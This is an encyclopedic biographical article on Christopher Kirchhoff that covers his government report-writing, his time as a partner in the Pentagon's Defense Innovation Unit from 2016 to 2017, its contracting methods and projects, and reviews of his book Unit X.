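# Christopher Kirchhoff: his career, the Defense Innovation Unit and his views on military AI

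## Education and government work before 2016

Christopher Kirchhoff is an American specialist in technology and national security. Before 2016 he spent more than a decade writing government reports on major failures and working as an aide at the Pentagon and the White House. In 2016 he became one of four partners running the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, at first DIUx), the Pentagon office in Silicon Valley that buys commercial technology for military use. He later wrote the book *Unit X* about the office with Raj Shah, a fellow partner.

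The table below draws on the Gates Cambridge and Warsaw Security Forum profiles, both titled *Christopher Kirchhoff*, and on dates from official reports and his interviews. Some dates are approximate.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Editor, staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
| Until about 2009 | Senior writer, Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction |
| From 2009 | Pentagon aide, first to the deputy secretary of defense |
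| About 2012 | Civilian special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Martin Dempsey |
| 2014 | Senior adviser to John Podesta, counselor to President Obama |
| About 2015 to 2016 | Director for strategic planning, National Security Council (NSC) |
| 2016 to 2017 | Partner, DIUx |
| After 2017 | Work for Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google |
| Spring 2024 | Policy residency at the AI company Anthropic |
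| By 2025 | Head of applied AI strategy and global security at the AI company Scale AI |

### Cambridge and the Columbia investigation

Kirchhoff graduated from Harvard in 2001 with a degree in history and science. He then went to Cambridge in the first class of scholars in the Gates Cambridge programme, which pays for postgraduate study by people from outside the United Kingdom. He took a master's degree in social and political science in 2002 and began a doctorate the same year. According to Gates Cambridge's *Security and risk in the 21st century* (2025), he got into security by accident. Technology had fascinated him as an undergraduate, and during his doctorate he got the chance to work on a disaster.

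The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Kirchhoff had studied technological breakdowns, and he took leave from his scholarship to join the investigation. In Gates Cambridge's *The future of warfare* (2024), he calls the work his first job out of college and says the investigation hired him as its "report writer".

The independent board had 13 members and about 120 investigators, and worked for nearly seven months. It traced the physical cause to insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank after lift-off and broke through the heat protection on the left wing. The board had decided early on that the accident was probably not random, and it also examined NASA's budgets, history and culture. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (Gehman, Barry and colleagues, 2003) concluded that the management practices overseeing the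 shuttle were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, attributed the organisational cause to NASA's loss of its checks and balances, Graham Warwick reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal. The board made 29 recommendations and wanted 15 of them in place before the shuttle flew again.

Kirchhoff's Gates Cambridge profile says that he "authored" the Columbia report and three later ones, on Iraq, big data and Ebola. SXSW's *Christopher Kirchhoff*, on a festival site where participants supply their own descriptions, says that he "penned" all four. However, NASA's catalogue credits the main volume of the Columbia report to board members. For the five supporting volumes, which hold technical documents and hearing transcripts, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume VI* (2003) lists Lester Reingold as lead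 editor, Kirchhoff as editor and Ariel Simon as assistant editor. An undated profile of Kirchhoff by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society also calls him the investigation report's editor. He is therefore best described as an editor of the report. An editor on such a staff may well draft much of the text, but the findings were the board's.

### The official history of Iraq's reconstruction

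Kirchhoff went to Baghdad for his second job. In *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War (Ep. 225)* (2024), an interview on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, he describes joining a team writing the official history of the American effort to rebuild Iraq. The team worked for the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), a watchdog that Congress had set up to oversee the spending of some $50 billion. Its members interviewed hundreds of people, from cabinet secretaries to contractors. General Dempsey, who would later employ Kirchhoff, was among the commanders who gave interviews or other help.

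SIGIR's *Hard Lessons* (2009) covers mid-2002 to the autumn of 2008. Its assessment of infrastructure is largely negative, with electricity and oil output still below targets that the occupation authority had set more than five years earlier. The programme did better with Iraq's security forces, which had reached "substantial operational capabilities" after several false starts. The report attributes heavy waste to the overuse of cost-plus contracts (which reimburse a contractor's costs and add a fee), high overheads and long delays. Known fraud was sometimes egregious but came to a small share of the total.

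Officials usually blamed the shortfalls on the violence. The report accepts this explanation, but also examines why the United States carried out an extensive building plan in such an unstable country. This leads to its central warning against large-scale reconstruction while serious conflict continues. It also finds a deeper weakness in Washington, where the government lacked both the structure and the resources for the job it took on in 2003. At least 62 offices and agencies eventually managed projects from the main reconstruction fund, but no one below the president had authority over all of them, and agencies often designed programmes to meet their own goals.

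SIGIR recommended a single, simpler set of purchasing rules for conflicts, because the ordinary federal rules had proved too complicated for officials who needed to hire contractors quickly in a war zone. Kirchhoff later encountered a similar problem at DIUx, where slow purchasing was the main obstacle in 2016, though the contractors were start-ups rather than construction firms.

Kirchhoff has a much stronger claim to authorship here. In the acknowledgements, the inspector general, Stuart Bowen, thanks "my two senior writers, Victoria Butler and Christopher Kirchhoff", and says they did nearly all of the work of writing it, including research trips to Iraq. The Harvard profile calls Kirchhoff "the lead writer" and leaves out Butler, but "co-writer" would be accurate. Kirchhoff also holds a civilian medal for hazardous duty in Iraq.

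### A theory of commissions

Kirchhoff drew on these two jobs in his doctoral dissertation, *Fixing the national security state*, which examines what official inquiries can do after a catastrophic failure that ordinary politics cannot contain. It uses the 9/11 Commission as background and closely studies the Columbia board and the Iraq Study Group, a panel that reviewed American policy in Iraq in 2006.

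Kirchhoff argues that large security bureaucracies develop fixed ways of seeing, and that the standing institutions meant to supervise them are poor at challenging these. He says a temporary commission can do better because it exists only to establish causes and often has the legal power to do so. In his view, a commission earns credibility by finding, documenting and publicizing the state's errors during the investigation, not from the eminence of its members, as most people assume. This work falls largely to the staff, so a commission's success depends heavily on having an aggressive professional staff, which he calls a "super staff". He followed the recommendations over several years and found that success is usually partial, because agencies resist and reforms stall.

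Kirchhoff had worked on the staff of one of the two bodies he studied, and his thesis gives staff a leading role. This experience gave him knowledge an outsider would lack, but also a reason to rate people like himself highly. Two cases are also a narrow basis for a general rule about commissions.

In the interview with Cowen he gave a simpler scheme, which he attributed to the political science literature:

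- A **disaster management commission** exists to take the blame off politicians. They hand an embarrassing problem to a panel of eminent people, and nobody hears of it again.
- An **agenda commission** takes on a complex subject before any catastrophe has forced the issue. His example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which he himself later served. He considers this the hardest kind to serve on.
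- A **crisis commission** follows a great political rupture, as the 9/11 Commission did.

Kirchhoff thinks crisis commissions work best because they follow an obvious breakdown, when everyone knows that something went badly wrong and officials and the public are readier to look at it afresh. He points out that the government adopted a very high share of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and that the inquiry uncovered facts about who knew what, and when, that would otherwise have stayed hidden. He concedes that commissions can fail. By his account, the first American commission tried to settle the Whiskey Rebellion of the 1790s, but George Washington still had to ride west.

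Kirchhoff told Cowen he learned from the research that experts are often wrong and that established practices sometimes kill people. When that happens, he said, it is time to reexamine everything.

The fellowship at Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society probably belongs to about 2008 or 2009. The programme's profile lists him as a past fellow and describes the Iraq study as recent work. It credits him with a master's degree from Cambridge but no doctorate, which suggests that he finished the dissertation after most of the work on *Hard Lessons*. (A line about DIUx is evidently a later addition.)

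### Pentagon aide

Kirchhoff joined the Pentagon as a political appointee in the Obama administration. From 2009 he was a liaison to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. He worked first on the deputy secretary's staff and later for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's highest-ranking officer. The job gave him access to all of DARPA's programmes, including secret ones. He recalls being impressed and then frustrated. He told Conversations with Tyler that DARPA had a better picture of future battlefields than the Army, Navy or Air Force, yet very few of its ideas became central to what the services bought. He blames this failure to adopt new technology on years of weak leadership at the top of the Pentagon.

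In cyber security, private companies owned most of the networks and infrastructure that the country depended on, while the intelligence agencies knew how foreign states planned to attack them. At first the agencies could not warn the companies' executives, who had no security clearances. Kirchhoff describes taking part in the Enduring Security Framework, under which executives received clearances and met officials to exchange information. He credits it with protecting American computers from an attack that an adversary had prepared, in a case the government has since declassified. He still cites the episode as a model for protecting AI companies without nationalising them.

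By 2012 he was working for Dempsey, and one of his first tasks was to organise a trip to Silicon Valley. He told the story in two interviews in 2024, the year *Unit X* came out. In ChinaTalk's *The Pentagon's Innovation Insurgents*, he recalls a breakfast with technologists including Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. Dempsey said he was on a "campaign of learning" and joked that Kirchhoff would lose his job if he learned nothing.

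At Google the party met Astro Teller, the head of the company's experimental laboratory, who briefed them on the self-driving car project that later became Waymo. One of the test cars, a Toyota Prius with a laser scanner on its roof, was parked beside General Dempsey's motorcade. Dempsey said he wanted a ride and got into the back seat, although this was unplanned and went against the security arrangements. He returned about 15 minutes later, having watched the car steer itself around a cyclist, and asked what the hardware cost. The engineers said about $3,000. Kirchhoff presents this as the moment when Dempsey grasped that consumer electronics would change warfare too.

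The price is doubtful. Press reports at the time put the cost of the roof scanner alone on Google's early cars at around $70,000. The engineers may have meant a single component or a future target, or Kirchhoff may have misremembered the figure after twelve years. His larger point would still hold at $70,000, which is very little for a military vehicle.

After the trip, Dempsey's executive assistant telephoned Kirchhoff and asked for a couple of pages justifying it. Someone had complained to the inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, that the group had spent public money on a "boondoggle" in California, and the inspector general was deciding whether to investigate. Kirchhoff tells the story as an example of how little authority officials have left and how a complaint can punish people who work against their institution's habits. This is only his account, and he does not say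 how the matter ended. Having co-written an inspector general's report, he would have known that asking for two pages about an expensive trip is also part of the office's ordinary job.

### Two White House reports

In 2014 Kirchhoff was a senior adviser to John Podesta. That January, President Obama asked Podesta to lead a 90-day review of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large data sets. The White House published the result in May as *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*. Its best-known finding was that such analysis could undermine long-standing civil rights protections in areas such as housing, credit and employment, because automated decisions can discriminate even when nobody intends it. Its recommendations included a consumer privacy bill of rights and a national standard for disclosing data breaches. Podesta and four other senior officials signed the report.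 Kirchhoff's biographies list him as the author, but in his 2024 interview with Gates Cambridge he said only that he had "worked on" it.

His role in the Ebola review is clearer. By then he was director for strategic planning at the NSC, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. In February 2015 the NSC began a study of the response to the West African epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people. The study involved 26 departments and agencies. In an article published by the magazine Majalla during the Covid-19 pandemic, Kirchhoff writes that he led the work under the national security adviser Susan Rice and the Ebola coordinator Ron Klain. He says he also wrote the 73-page report, which contained 21 findings and recommendations and was finished in the summer of 2016. The Week's *Former White House aide who wrote report on Ebola outbreak ...* (2020) also identifies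 him as the report's writer.

The report concluded that future epidemics could well be far more dangerous than Ebola, especially if the disease spread through the air and before symptoms appeared. It advised the government to plan for an epidemic "an order of magnitude or two more difficult", with far more spread inside the United States. Kirchhoff writes in the article that the country had been lucky, because Ebola does not spread through the air and broke out in a region with no direct flights to major cities. Even so, he writes, the response exposed gaps in every agency responsible for health or security. The military's Africa Command had no up-to-date pandemic plan, the Public Health Service was short of yellow fever vaccine for the staff it wanted to send, and single cases had overwhelmed the public health systems of New York and Texas.

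The administration had already begun to address these weaknesses. It paid for laboratories and disease detection abroad, planned to enlarge the network of American hospitals able to treat Ebola, and created an NSC directorate for global health security to press agencies to reform. In his article, Kirchhoff writes that after 2016 the hospital network did not grow as planned, Congress passed no comparable budget, and John Bolton closed the directorate in his first month as national security adviser. Kirchhoff was judging the successors of an administration he had served, and he acknowledges that nobody can know how much better the country would have coped with Covid-19 had the plans gone ahead.

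The Ebola review was an internal exercise by a standing institution, and the NSC did not publish it, which fits his dissertation rather well. *The New York Times* published the review in 2020, when the pandemic it had warned of was already under way. Kirchhoff had left the White House years earlier. In 2016 Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, ordered him to California to help run DIUx.

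## Relaunching the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, 2016 to 2017

### Carter's argument and the first DIUx

DIUx grew out of an argument that Carter had made fifteen years earlier, as a Harvard professor. During the Cold War the United States had made up for the Warsaw Pact's larger forces with better technology, most of which came from American laboratories and companies that worked mainly for the military. In *Keeping America's Military Edge* (2001), an article in Foreign Affairs, Carter warned that this was changing. In 1980 the Pentagon had paid for one-sixth of the $240 billion that Western countries spent on research and development. By 2000 the total had grown to $360 billion and the Pentagon's share had fallen to one-twelfth. These figures imply that its own spending fell from $40 billion to about $30 billion.

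Carter expected global companies, for which the Pentagon was a minor customer, to develop more and more of the technology that mattered in war. America's potential enemies could buy much of it too. The United States would therefore keep its lead only if it built commercial technology into its weapons faster than its rivals did, which meant hiring people who knew that technology and buying it the way companies do. In interviews Kirchhoff credits a book chapter from the same year, Carter, Lettre and Smith's *Keeping the Technological Edge* (2001), and sums up Carter's advice as becoming a "fast follower" of the commercial market.

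Carter became secretary of defense in February 2015 and announced DIUx that April. Kirchhoff told Conversations with Tyler that Carter had asked him to run the working group that came up with the concept. This is plausible, since Kirchhoff had handled technology for senior Pentagon officials and had organised General Dempsey's trip to Silicon Valley, but the only evidence for it is his own account. When Carter introduced him as a partner a year later, Carter listed his work for the Joint Chiefs, on the big data report and at the NSC, but did not mention that he had helped design the office.

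DIUx opened in August 2015 at Moffett Field, next to a Google facility. It had about 20 military and civilian staff, according to Nextgov's *Carter sizes up emerging technology in Silicon Valley visit* (2016). George Duchak, an experienced government official, directed it with help from Rear Admiral Brian Hendrickson, a decorated Navy SEAL. Their main job was to introduce companies to the parts of the military that might want their products.

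The Belfer Center's *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up* reproduces a statement in which Carter gave a favourable account of their work. He wrote that in eight months the team had made contact with more than 500 entrepreneurs and firms and found possible funding for nearly two dozen projects. The armed services' deputy chief information officers were less impressed. In Breaking Defense's *SecDef Carter Unveils DIUX 2.0; Cans Current Leadership*, published on the day of the relaunch, none of them named anything DIUx had done for them, and several said it was too early to judge.

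People close to the office disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Slayton of Stanford's Hoover Institution had told Breaking Defense in 2015 that the military's approach was "too traditional" for Silicon Valley. FitzGerald and Schulman (2016), in *DIUx, Silicon Valley, and Innovation at the Pentagon*, put more emphasis on the office's design. Even people inside DIUx described its mission differently, and a small new team could not easily get through Pentagon red tape under scrutiny. FitzGerald and Schulman did not consider DIUx a failure, because it had laid the groundwork and exposed the rules that Carter needed to change. Kirchhoff also blames the design. He had once sat on a folding chair through a briefing at the office and felt glad that he did not work there. He told ChinaTalk that Carter sent Todd Park, a former US chief technology officer, to investigate.

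### Four partners

Carter relaunched the office on 11 May 2016 as "DIUx 2.0". He moved its director, Duchak, to another job at the Pentagon and replaced him with four partners. Raj Shah, an Air National Guard fighter pilot who had co-founded a technology start-up, became managing partner. Isaac Taylor had run operations at Google's experimental laboratory, Google X. Vishaal Hariprasad, an Air Force reservist, had co-founded a cybersecurity company. Kirchhoff, the fourth partner, was the only one who came straight from a government post. Carter also announced a second office in Boston and a request to Congress for $30 million.

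The relaunch took DIUx out of the Pentagon's usual acquisition chain. "DIUx will report directly to me," Carter said, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *Carter Announces Version 2.0 of Defense Innovation Unit Experimental* (2016). He added that he could not let everybody do that. Under the office's charter, the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx)* (2016), the managing partner reported slightly less directly, to Carter's chief of staff or someone else Carter chose. The partners were to make key decisions together when possible, but Shah had authority over the other three.

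Kirchhoff's biographies describe his position differently. The Warsaw Security Forum profile calls him a "Founding Partner", and Gates Cambridge says he "created and led" the office. An Aspen Ideas biography from his time at DIUx calls him "one of four partners", which is the most exact. "Founding partner" is fair if it means one of the first four people to hold the title, since the partnership was new in May 2016. But DIUx had been open since August 2015, and Carter called Duchak its founding director. "Created and led" overstates Kirchhoff's role, because Carter created the office and Shah led it, even if Kirchhoff ran the working group.

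### The waiver authority

Kirchhoff and Shah had watched the first team struggle, and they set conditions before they took the job. Kirchhoff told ChinaTalk that they wanted Carter's personal backing and a new power called "waiver authority". The partners could ask for an exemption from any Pentagon policy or procedure that blocked DIUx's work, though not from laws. The official responsible for the policy had 14 days to answer, and a refusal went immediately to Carter. Kirchhoff calls waiver authority the most important tool DIUx had in its early days.

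The charter largely supports his account. It gave the official 10 business days, the same two weeks he describes. Its rule on refusals was weaker than in his account. The official had to document the reasons in full, and the immediate office of the secretary and deputy secretary could review them, but a refusal did not automatically go to Carter. Nor did the charter grant the waiver if the official missed the deadline. Much of the power probably came from the threat of review, since an official who might once have let a request sit now had to write down a reason that Carter's staff could read. That threat depended on how much the secretary cared about the office.

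Kirchhoff negotiated the charter himself. Soon after the relaunch, he says, Carter's staff called to say that the secretary would be in Boston in three weeks and wanted the charter ready by then. The Pentagon office that wrote such documents normally sent drafts to hundreds of other offices, any of which could object. Its staff told Kirchhoff that their fastest charter, for an organisation set up during the Iraq War, had taken 18 months. When one of them insisted that three weeks was impossible, he offered to tell Carter personally who had said so.

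Carter approved the charter on 5 July 2016, eight weeks after the relaunch, which was very quick if the previous record was 18 months. Kirchhoff remembers the charter arriving some weeks after the Boston trip, but according to the Department of Defense, Carter opened the Boston office on 26 July, three weeks after the charter took effect. Kirchhoff either has the order reversed or is thinking of an earlier visit.

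Carter also had reason to hurry because the House had passed a bill that would withhold a fifth of DIUx's budget until the Pentagon explained the office's mission and how it would measure success. Nextgov's *DOD memo clarifies DIUX mission* (2016) described the charter as an apparent answer to these demands. The charter gave DIUx a stated mission and created a review group under the deputy secretary to examine its projects. It also required the Pentagon's acquisition chief to lend the office contracting staff and the general counsel to place a lawyer there.

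### Section 815 and the commercial solutions opening

Waivers could remove individual obstacles, but DIUx also needed a faster way to sign contracts. Kirchhoff says most large contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, took 18 to 24 months, and that investors withdrew support from start-ups that pursued them.

The Pentagon already had an alternative in "other transactions", agreements exempt from most of the ordinary purchasing rules. DARPA had been able to use them since 1989, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), and the defence act for 1994 authorised them for weapons prototypes. Kirchhoff says their weakness was that the Pentagon could not go straight from a successful trial to buying the product in quantity. It had to run a new competition, which a larger company with more experience of the system might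 win.

Lauren Dailey, a 29-year-old acquisition specialist, found a way around this. She had joined DIUx under Duchak, so the relaunched office owed its best-known idea to someone from the first team. She had been reading the defence act for 2016 at night and noticed a passage in section 815. In the partners' first week she brought it to them, along with a 20-page paper on how to use it. (Official publications from 2016 quote a Lauren Schmidt, DIUx's "pathways director", who is probably the same person.)

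The text reproduced in Wifcon's *Amendments to other transaction authority* lets the Pentagon award a production contract "without the use of competitive procedures" after a trial, on three conditions: the trial agreement must provide for such an award, the Pentagon must have chosen the company competitively for the trial, and the company must have completed the trial successfully. The trial itself must also qualify, usually by including a "nontraditional" contractor in a significant role. Such a contractor has not recently held a defence contract under the full federal cost accounting standards. Most start-ups meet this test, as do many large companies that sell mainly to the public.

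In Goldsmith, Kirchhoff and Patja's *Christopher Kirchhoff on How the Pentagon and Silicon Valley Are Transforming ...* (2024), a Lawfare podcast interview, Kirchhoff says a company could prove that one drone worked and sell the Army 10,000 the next day without renegotiating. That overstates the law, which removes the second competition. Somebody still has to write the production contract, and some part of the military needs money in its budget for it.

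Kirchhoff also recalls Dailey calling the passage "a giant loophole", but Congress had intended this use. The negotiators who settled the final text wrote that wider use of other transactions would help the Pentagon reach new sources of innovation, "such as Silicon Valley startup companies". They described the production clause as a clarification, which suggests that some route to production already existed on paper. Dailey saw that DIUx could build a whole purchasing procedure on the clause.

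DIUx launched that procedure, the commercial solutions opening, in June 2016. It combined other transactions with the open calls for ideas that the Pentagon already used for research. DIUx (2016) set out the steps in a guide for other Pentagon offices:

1. DIUx posts a problem on its website, usually in no more than a paragraph of plain language.
2. Companies reply with up to five pages or fifteen slides about their product and themselves. DIUx and the military customer judge each reply on its own merits, not against the others.
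3. Promising companies pitch the idea and give a rough cost and schedule.
4. The company, DIUx and the customer design the trial together.
5. The company submits a formal proposal, and an Army contracting office in New Jersey, which has the legal authority to sign, negotiates the terms.
6. If the trial succeeds, a production contract can follow without another competition.

Some of this speed came from dropping safeguards. DIUx did not have to show that a price met the usual "fair and reasonable" standard, and the Buy American Act did not apply. In slides from March 2017, DIUx (2017) told companies that its awards were "unprotestable", meaning that losing bidders could not formally challenge them. Congress's auditors could examine the records of agreements above $5 million, unless the company had given no government body audit access in the previous year. A House committee supported wider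 use of other transactions but said it would keep watching for abuse.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*, Shah says a young company has to prove its worth to investors about every 18 months to raise more money. If a company raises money in January and answers a military request the same day, an ordinary contract, which takes 18 to 24 months, arrives between July of the following year and the January after that. The company must return to its investors that July, with at best a newly signed contract. With a DIUx contract, which took about two months, it can start work in March and has 16 months to finish a trial and perhaps win a production order.

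The advantage depends on how slow the ordinary process was, and DIUx's own people gave different figures. The figure in its 2017 slides was more than 18 months. In 2024 Shah put the average acquisition process at three to four years, which probably covers more than signing a contract. In Ferdinando's *DIUx Official*, a Pentagon news report from October 2016, Schmidt said a typical contract could take six months or even a year. On her figures, the start-up in the example would have its contract at least six months before it needed new money, so the wait would be a real handicap but not a prohibitive one.

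The founders also differ on how long DIUx contracts took. Shah says 60 days, while Kirchhoff told Goldsmith and colleagues that an agreement of this kind could take 10 to 14 days. Shah's figure is close to the average in DIUx's records from 2016. The first 12 awards took an average of 59 days from a company's first reply to the signed agreement, and the fastest, which was the first, took 31 days. Kirchhoff may have been thinking of the Pentagon's approval of the new procedure, which by his account took just over two weeks.

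These first 12 agreements came to about $36 million by the end of September 2016. Shah said at the time that military customers had put in three dollars for every dollar from DIUx, so DIUx's own share was about $9 million. By March 2017 the total was 20 contracts worth $43 million. Shah later recalled "dozens of contracts a quarter", which does not fit this period. The sums were small by Pentagon standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) put all the department's spending on prototype agreements at $2.1 billion in 2017, which was less than 1 percent of its contract spending.

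### Early projects

The Department of Defense's *DIUx 2.0*, a fact sheet from July 2016, lists three early purchases: small drones that could fly inside caves and buildings without satellite navigation, software that searched social media for extremist images, and wind-powered drones that could stay at sea for months. In May, Carter had already listed wind-powered drones among the achievements of Duchak's team. At least one of the relaunched office's early successes therefore seems to have begun under the old leadership.

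The most ambitious project was a plan to watch North Korea with small radar satellites. North Korea was building long-range missiles in growing numbers, and American planners feared that it might one day fire more than their interceptors could stop. To prevent that, they would have to find the missiles and destroy them on the ground. Radar works through cloud and darkness, but it needs so much power that until then almost all radar satellites had been large government ones. A start-up called Capella Space had found a way to fit the equipment into a much smaller satellite.

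Kirchhoff says the secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs liked the idea and directed $50 million to DIUx for it. The money never arrived. By his account, officials held Capella back because a cheap alternative might have weakened support for another contractor's spy satellite programme, which was years late, billions of dollars over budget and in need of fresh approval from Congress. This is one side of a dispute over mostly secret programmes, and Kirchhoff says the reasons were complicated. He counts the episode as one of DIUx's failures.

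DIUx spent no money on Joby Aviation, which was building an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Joby had plenty of investors but wanted to use a military test range, and DIUx arranged this. The project shows that DIUx could sometimes offer a company something more useful than a contract. Kirchhoff says the Air Force now has a fleet of Joby's aircraft in operation. That is generous, since the few aircraft Joby had delivered by 2024 were mainly for testing and training.

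In 2017 DIUx also set up what Kirchhoff calls the military's first commercial drone unit, which tested ways to attack with cheap drones and defend against them. In his Conversations with Tyler interview, he did not say what the unit cost or what results it produced.

### Resistance in Washington

The partners had expected trouble in Silicon Valley, where Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had angered many engineers. Kirchhoff describes persuading them that military work could be ethical as one of DIUx's two urgent tasks. Shah, however, remembers the problem as one of business rather than philosophy, and says most of DIUx's battles were in the Pentagon and Congress. He took 60 overnight flights to Washington to deal with them.

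According to Kirchhoff, two days after the relaunch a contact in Congress told Shah that someone had cut DIUx's budget for the coming year to zero. The partners flew to Washington to see the two congressional staff members responsible. One worked for a member from Indiana and wanted more of the money to go to that state. The other admitted privately to Shah that he was angry with Carter, who had refused him a military aircraft for an official trip. Congress later restored the money, and the office's first full-year budget was $30 million.

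Shah also recalls a dispute over air travel. But these decisions went against both men, and Congress had better reasons for doubt as well. Nextgov reported at the time that lawmakers liked the idea of DIUx but were reluctant to fund it without a clear mission and a way to measure results. FitzGerald and Schulman, who supported Carter's plans, had also found that the first DIUx had too many missions.

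On the flight to Washington, the partners learned that their government credit cards had stopped working. Kirchhoff says the staff of the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer cancelled the cards out of spite instead of transferring them to DIUx's new administrators. He may be right about the motive, but DIUx had just left that office's chain of command, and a careless handover could also have caused the cancellation. Kirchhoff told the Council on Foreign Relations that senior officers, by contrast, were among DIUx's biggest backers and put it in touch with commanders who wanted to try new technology.

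Carter had paired Kirchhoff with Shah because Kirchhoff knew Washington and Shah knew Silicon Valley. Kirchhoff says he "couldn't read a balance sheet". Besides negotiating the charter, he flew to Washington with Dailey to win approval for her procedure from the Pentagon's head of acquisition policy, its chief acquisition lawyer and its general counsel. Shah confirms they made the trip. The legal idea and the paper were Dailey's, and the Army's contracting office signed the agreements.

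Kirchhoff worked at DIUx for less than 20 months, a period he remembers as "a really exciting couple of years." He started in May 2016, and his Warsaw Security Forum profile lists 2017 as the year he left but doesn't give the month.

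## The book "Unit X" and outside assessments of the office

Scribner published Shah and Kirchhoff's 336-page *Unit X* in July 2024, seven years after Kirchhoff left DIUx. It made the Financial Times shortlist for business book of the year. The first half follows the relaunched office from 2016, and the second covers the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the threat from China, the war in Ukraine and the pair's later work in venture capital.

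### The fighter and the phone

Glenn Gerstell's review for The Cipher Brief, *"Hacking" the Pentagon to Unclog its Technological Arteries*, retells one of the book's main stories. It takes place in Qatar, at the air operations centre that controlled military flights over 21 countries. When Shah visited in October 2016 with members of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, airmen were planning aerial refuelling by reading figures aloud to each other and moving magnetic pucks around a whiteboard. This method could not keep up with the more than 1,500 flights a day, so the centre often had to launch a tanker for a single refuelling. Northrop Grumman, one of the few large "prime contractors" that build most major US weapons, was in the eighth year of an overhaul that was late and over budget. DIUx assembled a team of programmers, who built a working app in six months.

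Fred Kaplan, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, put the cost of the app at $1.5 million and Northrop's spending so far at $745 million. Northrop's contract covered much more than tankers, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but the app did give the airmen a tool they could use.

The book's cover illustrates the same point with an F-35 fighter and an iPhone. Kirchhoff told ChinaTalk that the F-35 still runs on PowerPC processors and became fully operational only in 2016, when there were already "fifth-generation iPhones". His comparison understates the gap, since Apple released the iPhone 5 in 2012 and was selling the iPhone 7 by the end of 2016. In his Lawfare interview, he blamed the aircraft's dated technology on the long gap between finalizing a design and flying it. The machine-made transcript of that interview has him calling the F-35 a "700 million dollar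 fighter", several times the real price of about $100 million, though the error may not be his.

The comparison is fair for computing but is little guide to the rest of the aircraft. A faster chip does not make a fighter harder to see on radar. Engineers also have to prove that flight software is safe on the exact hardware that will run it, which is one reason aircraft keep old processors. Shah's own experience is better evidence. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2006 he flew an F-16 along the Iran-Iraq border without a moving map to show him which side he was on. A pilot renting a small Cessna could have had one on a pocket computer with $100 software. Shah and others in his squadron took pocket computers into their cockpits.

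Kirchhoff and Shah conclude from this that money should move from older weapons to new companies. In a passage that ChinaTalk quotes from the book, Kirchhoff calls continuing with existing programmes and budgets "a strategy for losing a future war in China". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that most observers think aircraft carriers cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and asked whether the United States should give up some future carriers to pay for more experimental systems. He estimated that Replicator, the Pentagon's main programme for buying cheap drones in quantity, made up 0.7 percent of the department's weapons spending. Shah asked whether the share should be 1 percent or 5 percent. He said everyone favours innovation until they have to decide how many fighters, carriers or troops to give up, and that Congress makes these choices even harder.

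### Two participants and their reviewers

A memoir by two of the four partners is good evidence of what they wanted, what they tried and how they experienced the resistance, but much weaker evidence of why other people resisted. The book presents the officials and congressional staff who blocked DIUx as the authors saw them, and some of Kirchhoff's stories in interviews, such as the one about the charter, differ from the documents. The authors also cannot show what would have happened without DIUx. Bilal (2025), reviewing *Unit X* for the Journal of Aerospace & Security Studies, observes that they "cast themselves as a high-tech Special Forces group" fighting the Pentagon's bureaucracy.

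Shah and Kirchhoff also have an interest in the book's argument. Shah is managing partner of Shield Capital, which invests in companies whose technology has both commercial and national security uses. Firms like his would benefit if the Pentagon moved money from prime contractors to start-ups. Kirchhoff was still advising DIU when the book came out, according to his publisher's biography, and he later joined Scale AI, a company that DIU had helped to grow. The publisher discloses the two connections that existed at the time. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that the book is not an independent assessment of DIU or of the industry.

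Reviewers mostly liked the story. A reviewer for Wavell Room, a British defence website, thought the book made Pentagon purchasing a thrilling read. Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, gave the book top marks and thought it was best on the fights inside the Pentagon and Congress. He found the second half informative but less exciting.

Gerstell mainly criticized the book's proposals. He considered Shah's five pages of policy ideas, which include mandatory national service and immigration reform, good but hardly new. He found little about purchasing, where Shah and Kirchhoff had most to offer, beyond a call for shorter cycles and more of Silicon Valley's attitude. He saw few signs that the Pentagon had changed how it buys major weapons, and could not tell whether the subtitle, *How the Pentagon and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Future of War*, was "descriptive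 or aspirational".

Sam Winter-Levy was more sceptical in Foreign Policy. He called the book readable and insightful but "at times hyperbolic", and argued that commercial technology had not yet revolutionised warfare. The publisher's description is open to this criticism, since it compares the change under way to the invention of gunpowder.

Defence institutions also published reviews of the book. Robert Bradford's *Book Review* (2025), for the US Army War College, discusses whether the Pentagon and Silicon Valley can cooperate. Pia Hüsch's *Book Review* appeared in the journal of RUSI, a British defence institute.

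### The 70 billion dollar claim

The figure most often attached to Kirchhoff's work at DIUx is $70 billion, but sources differ on what it measures. Kirchhoff told the Council on Foreign Relations that the "new way of contracting" was responsible for $70 billion of purchases. Axios' *Saving a key bridge between Pentagon, Silicon Valley from the axe* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had bought $70 billion of technology "through the unit". The introduction to his Conversations with Tyler interview says Kirchhoff's own efforts made him "responsible for" the whole sum. By 2025 his Warsaw Security Forum profile put the figure at $80 billion and described the contracting method as a pathway for start-ups.

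Shah was more careful, saying that the $70 billion had come through many organisations and that DIUx itself did "a couple hundred million in the first two years". Most of that smaller sum must have come after March 2017, when DIUx's total was $43 million.

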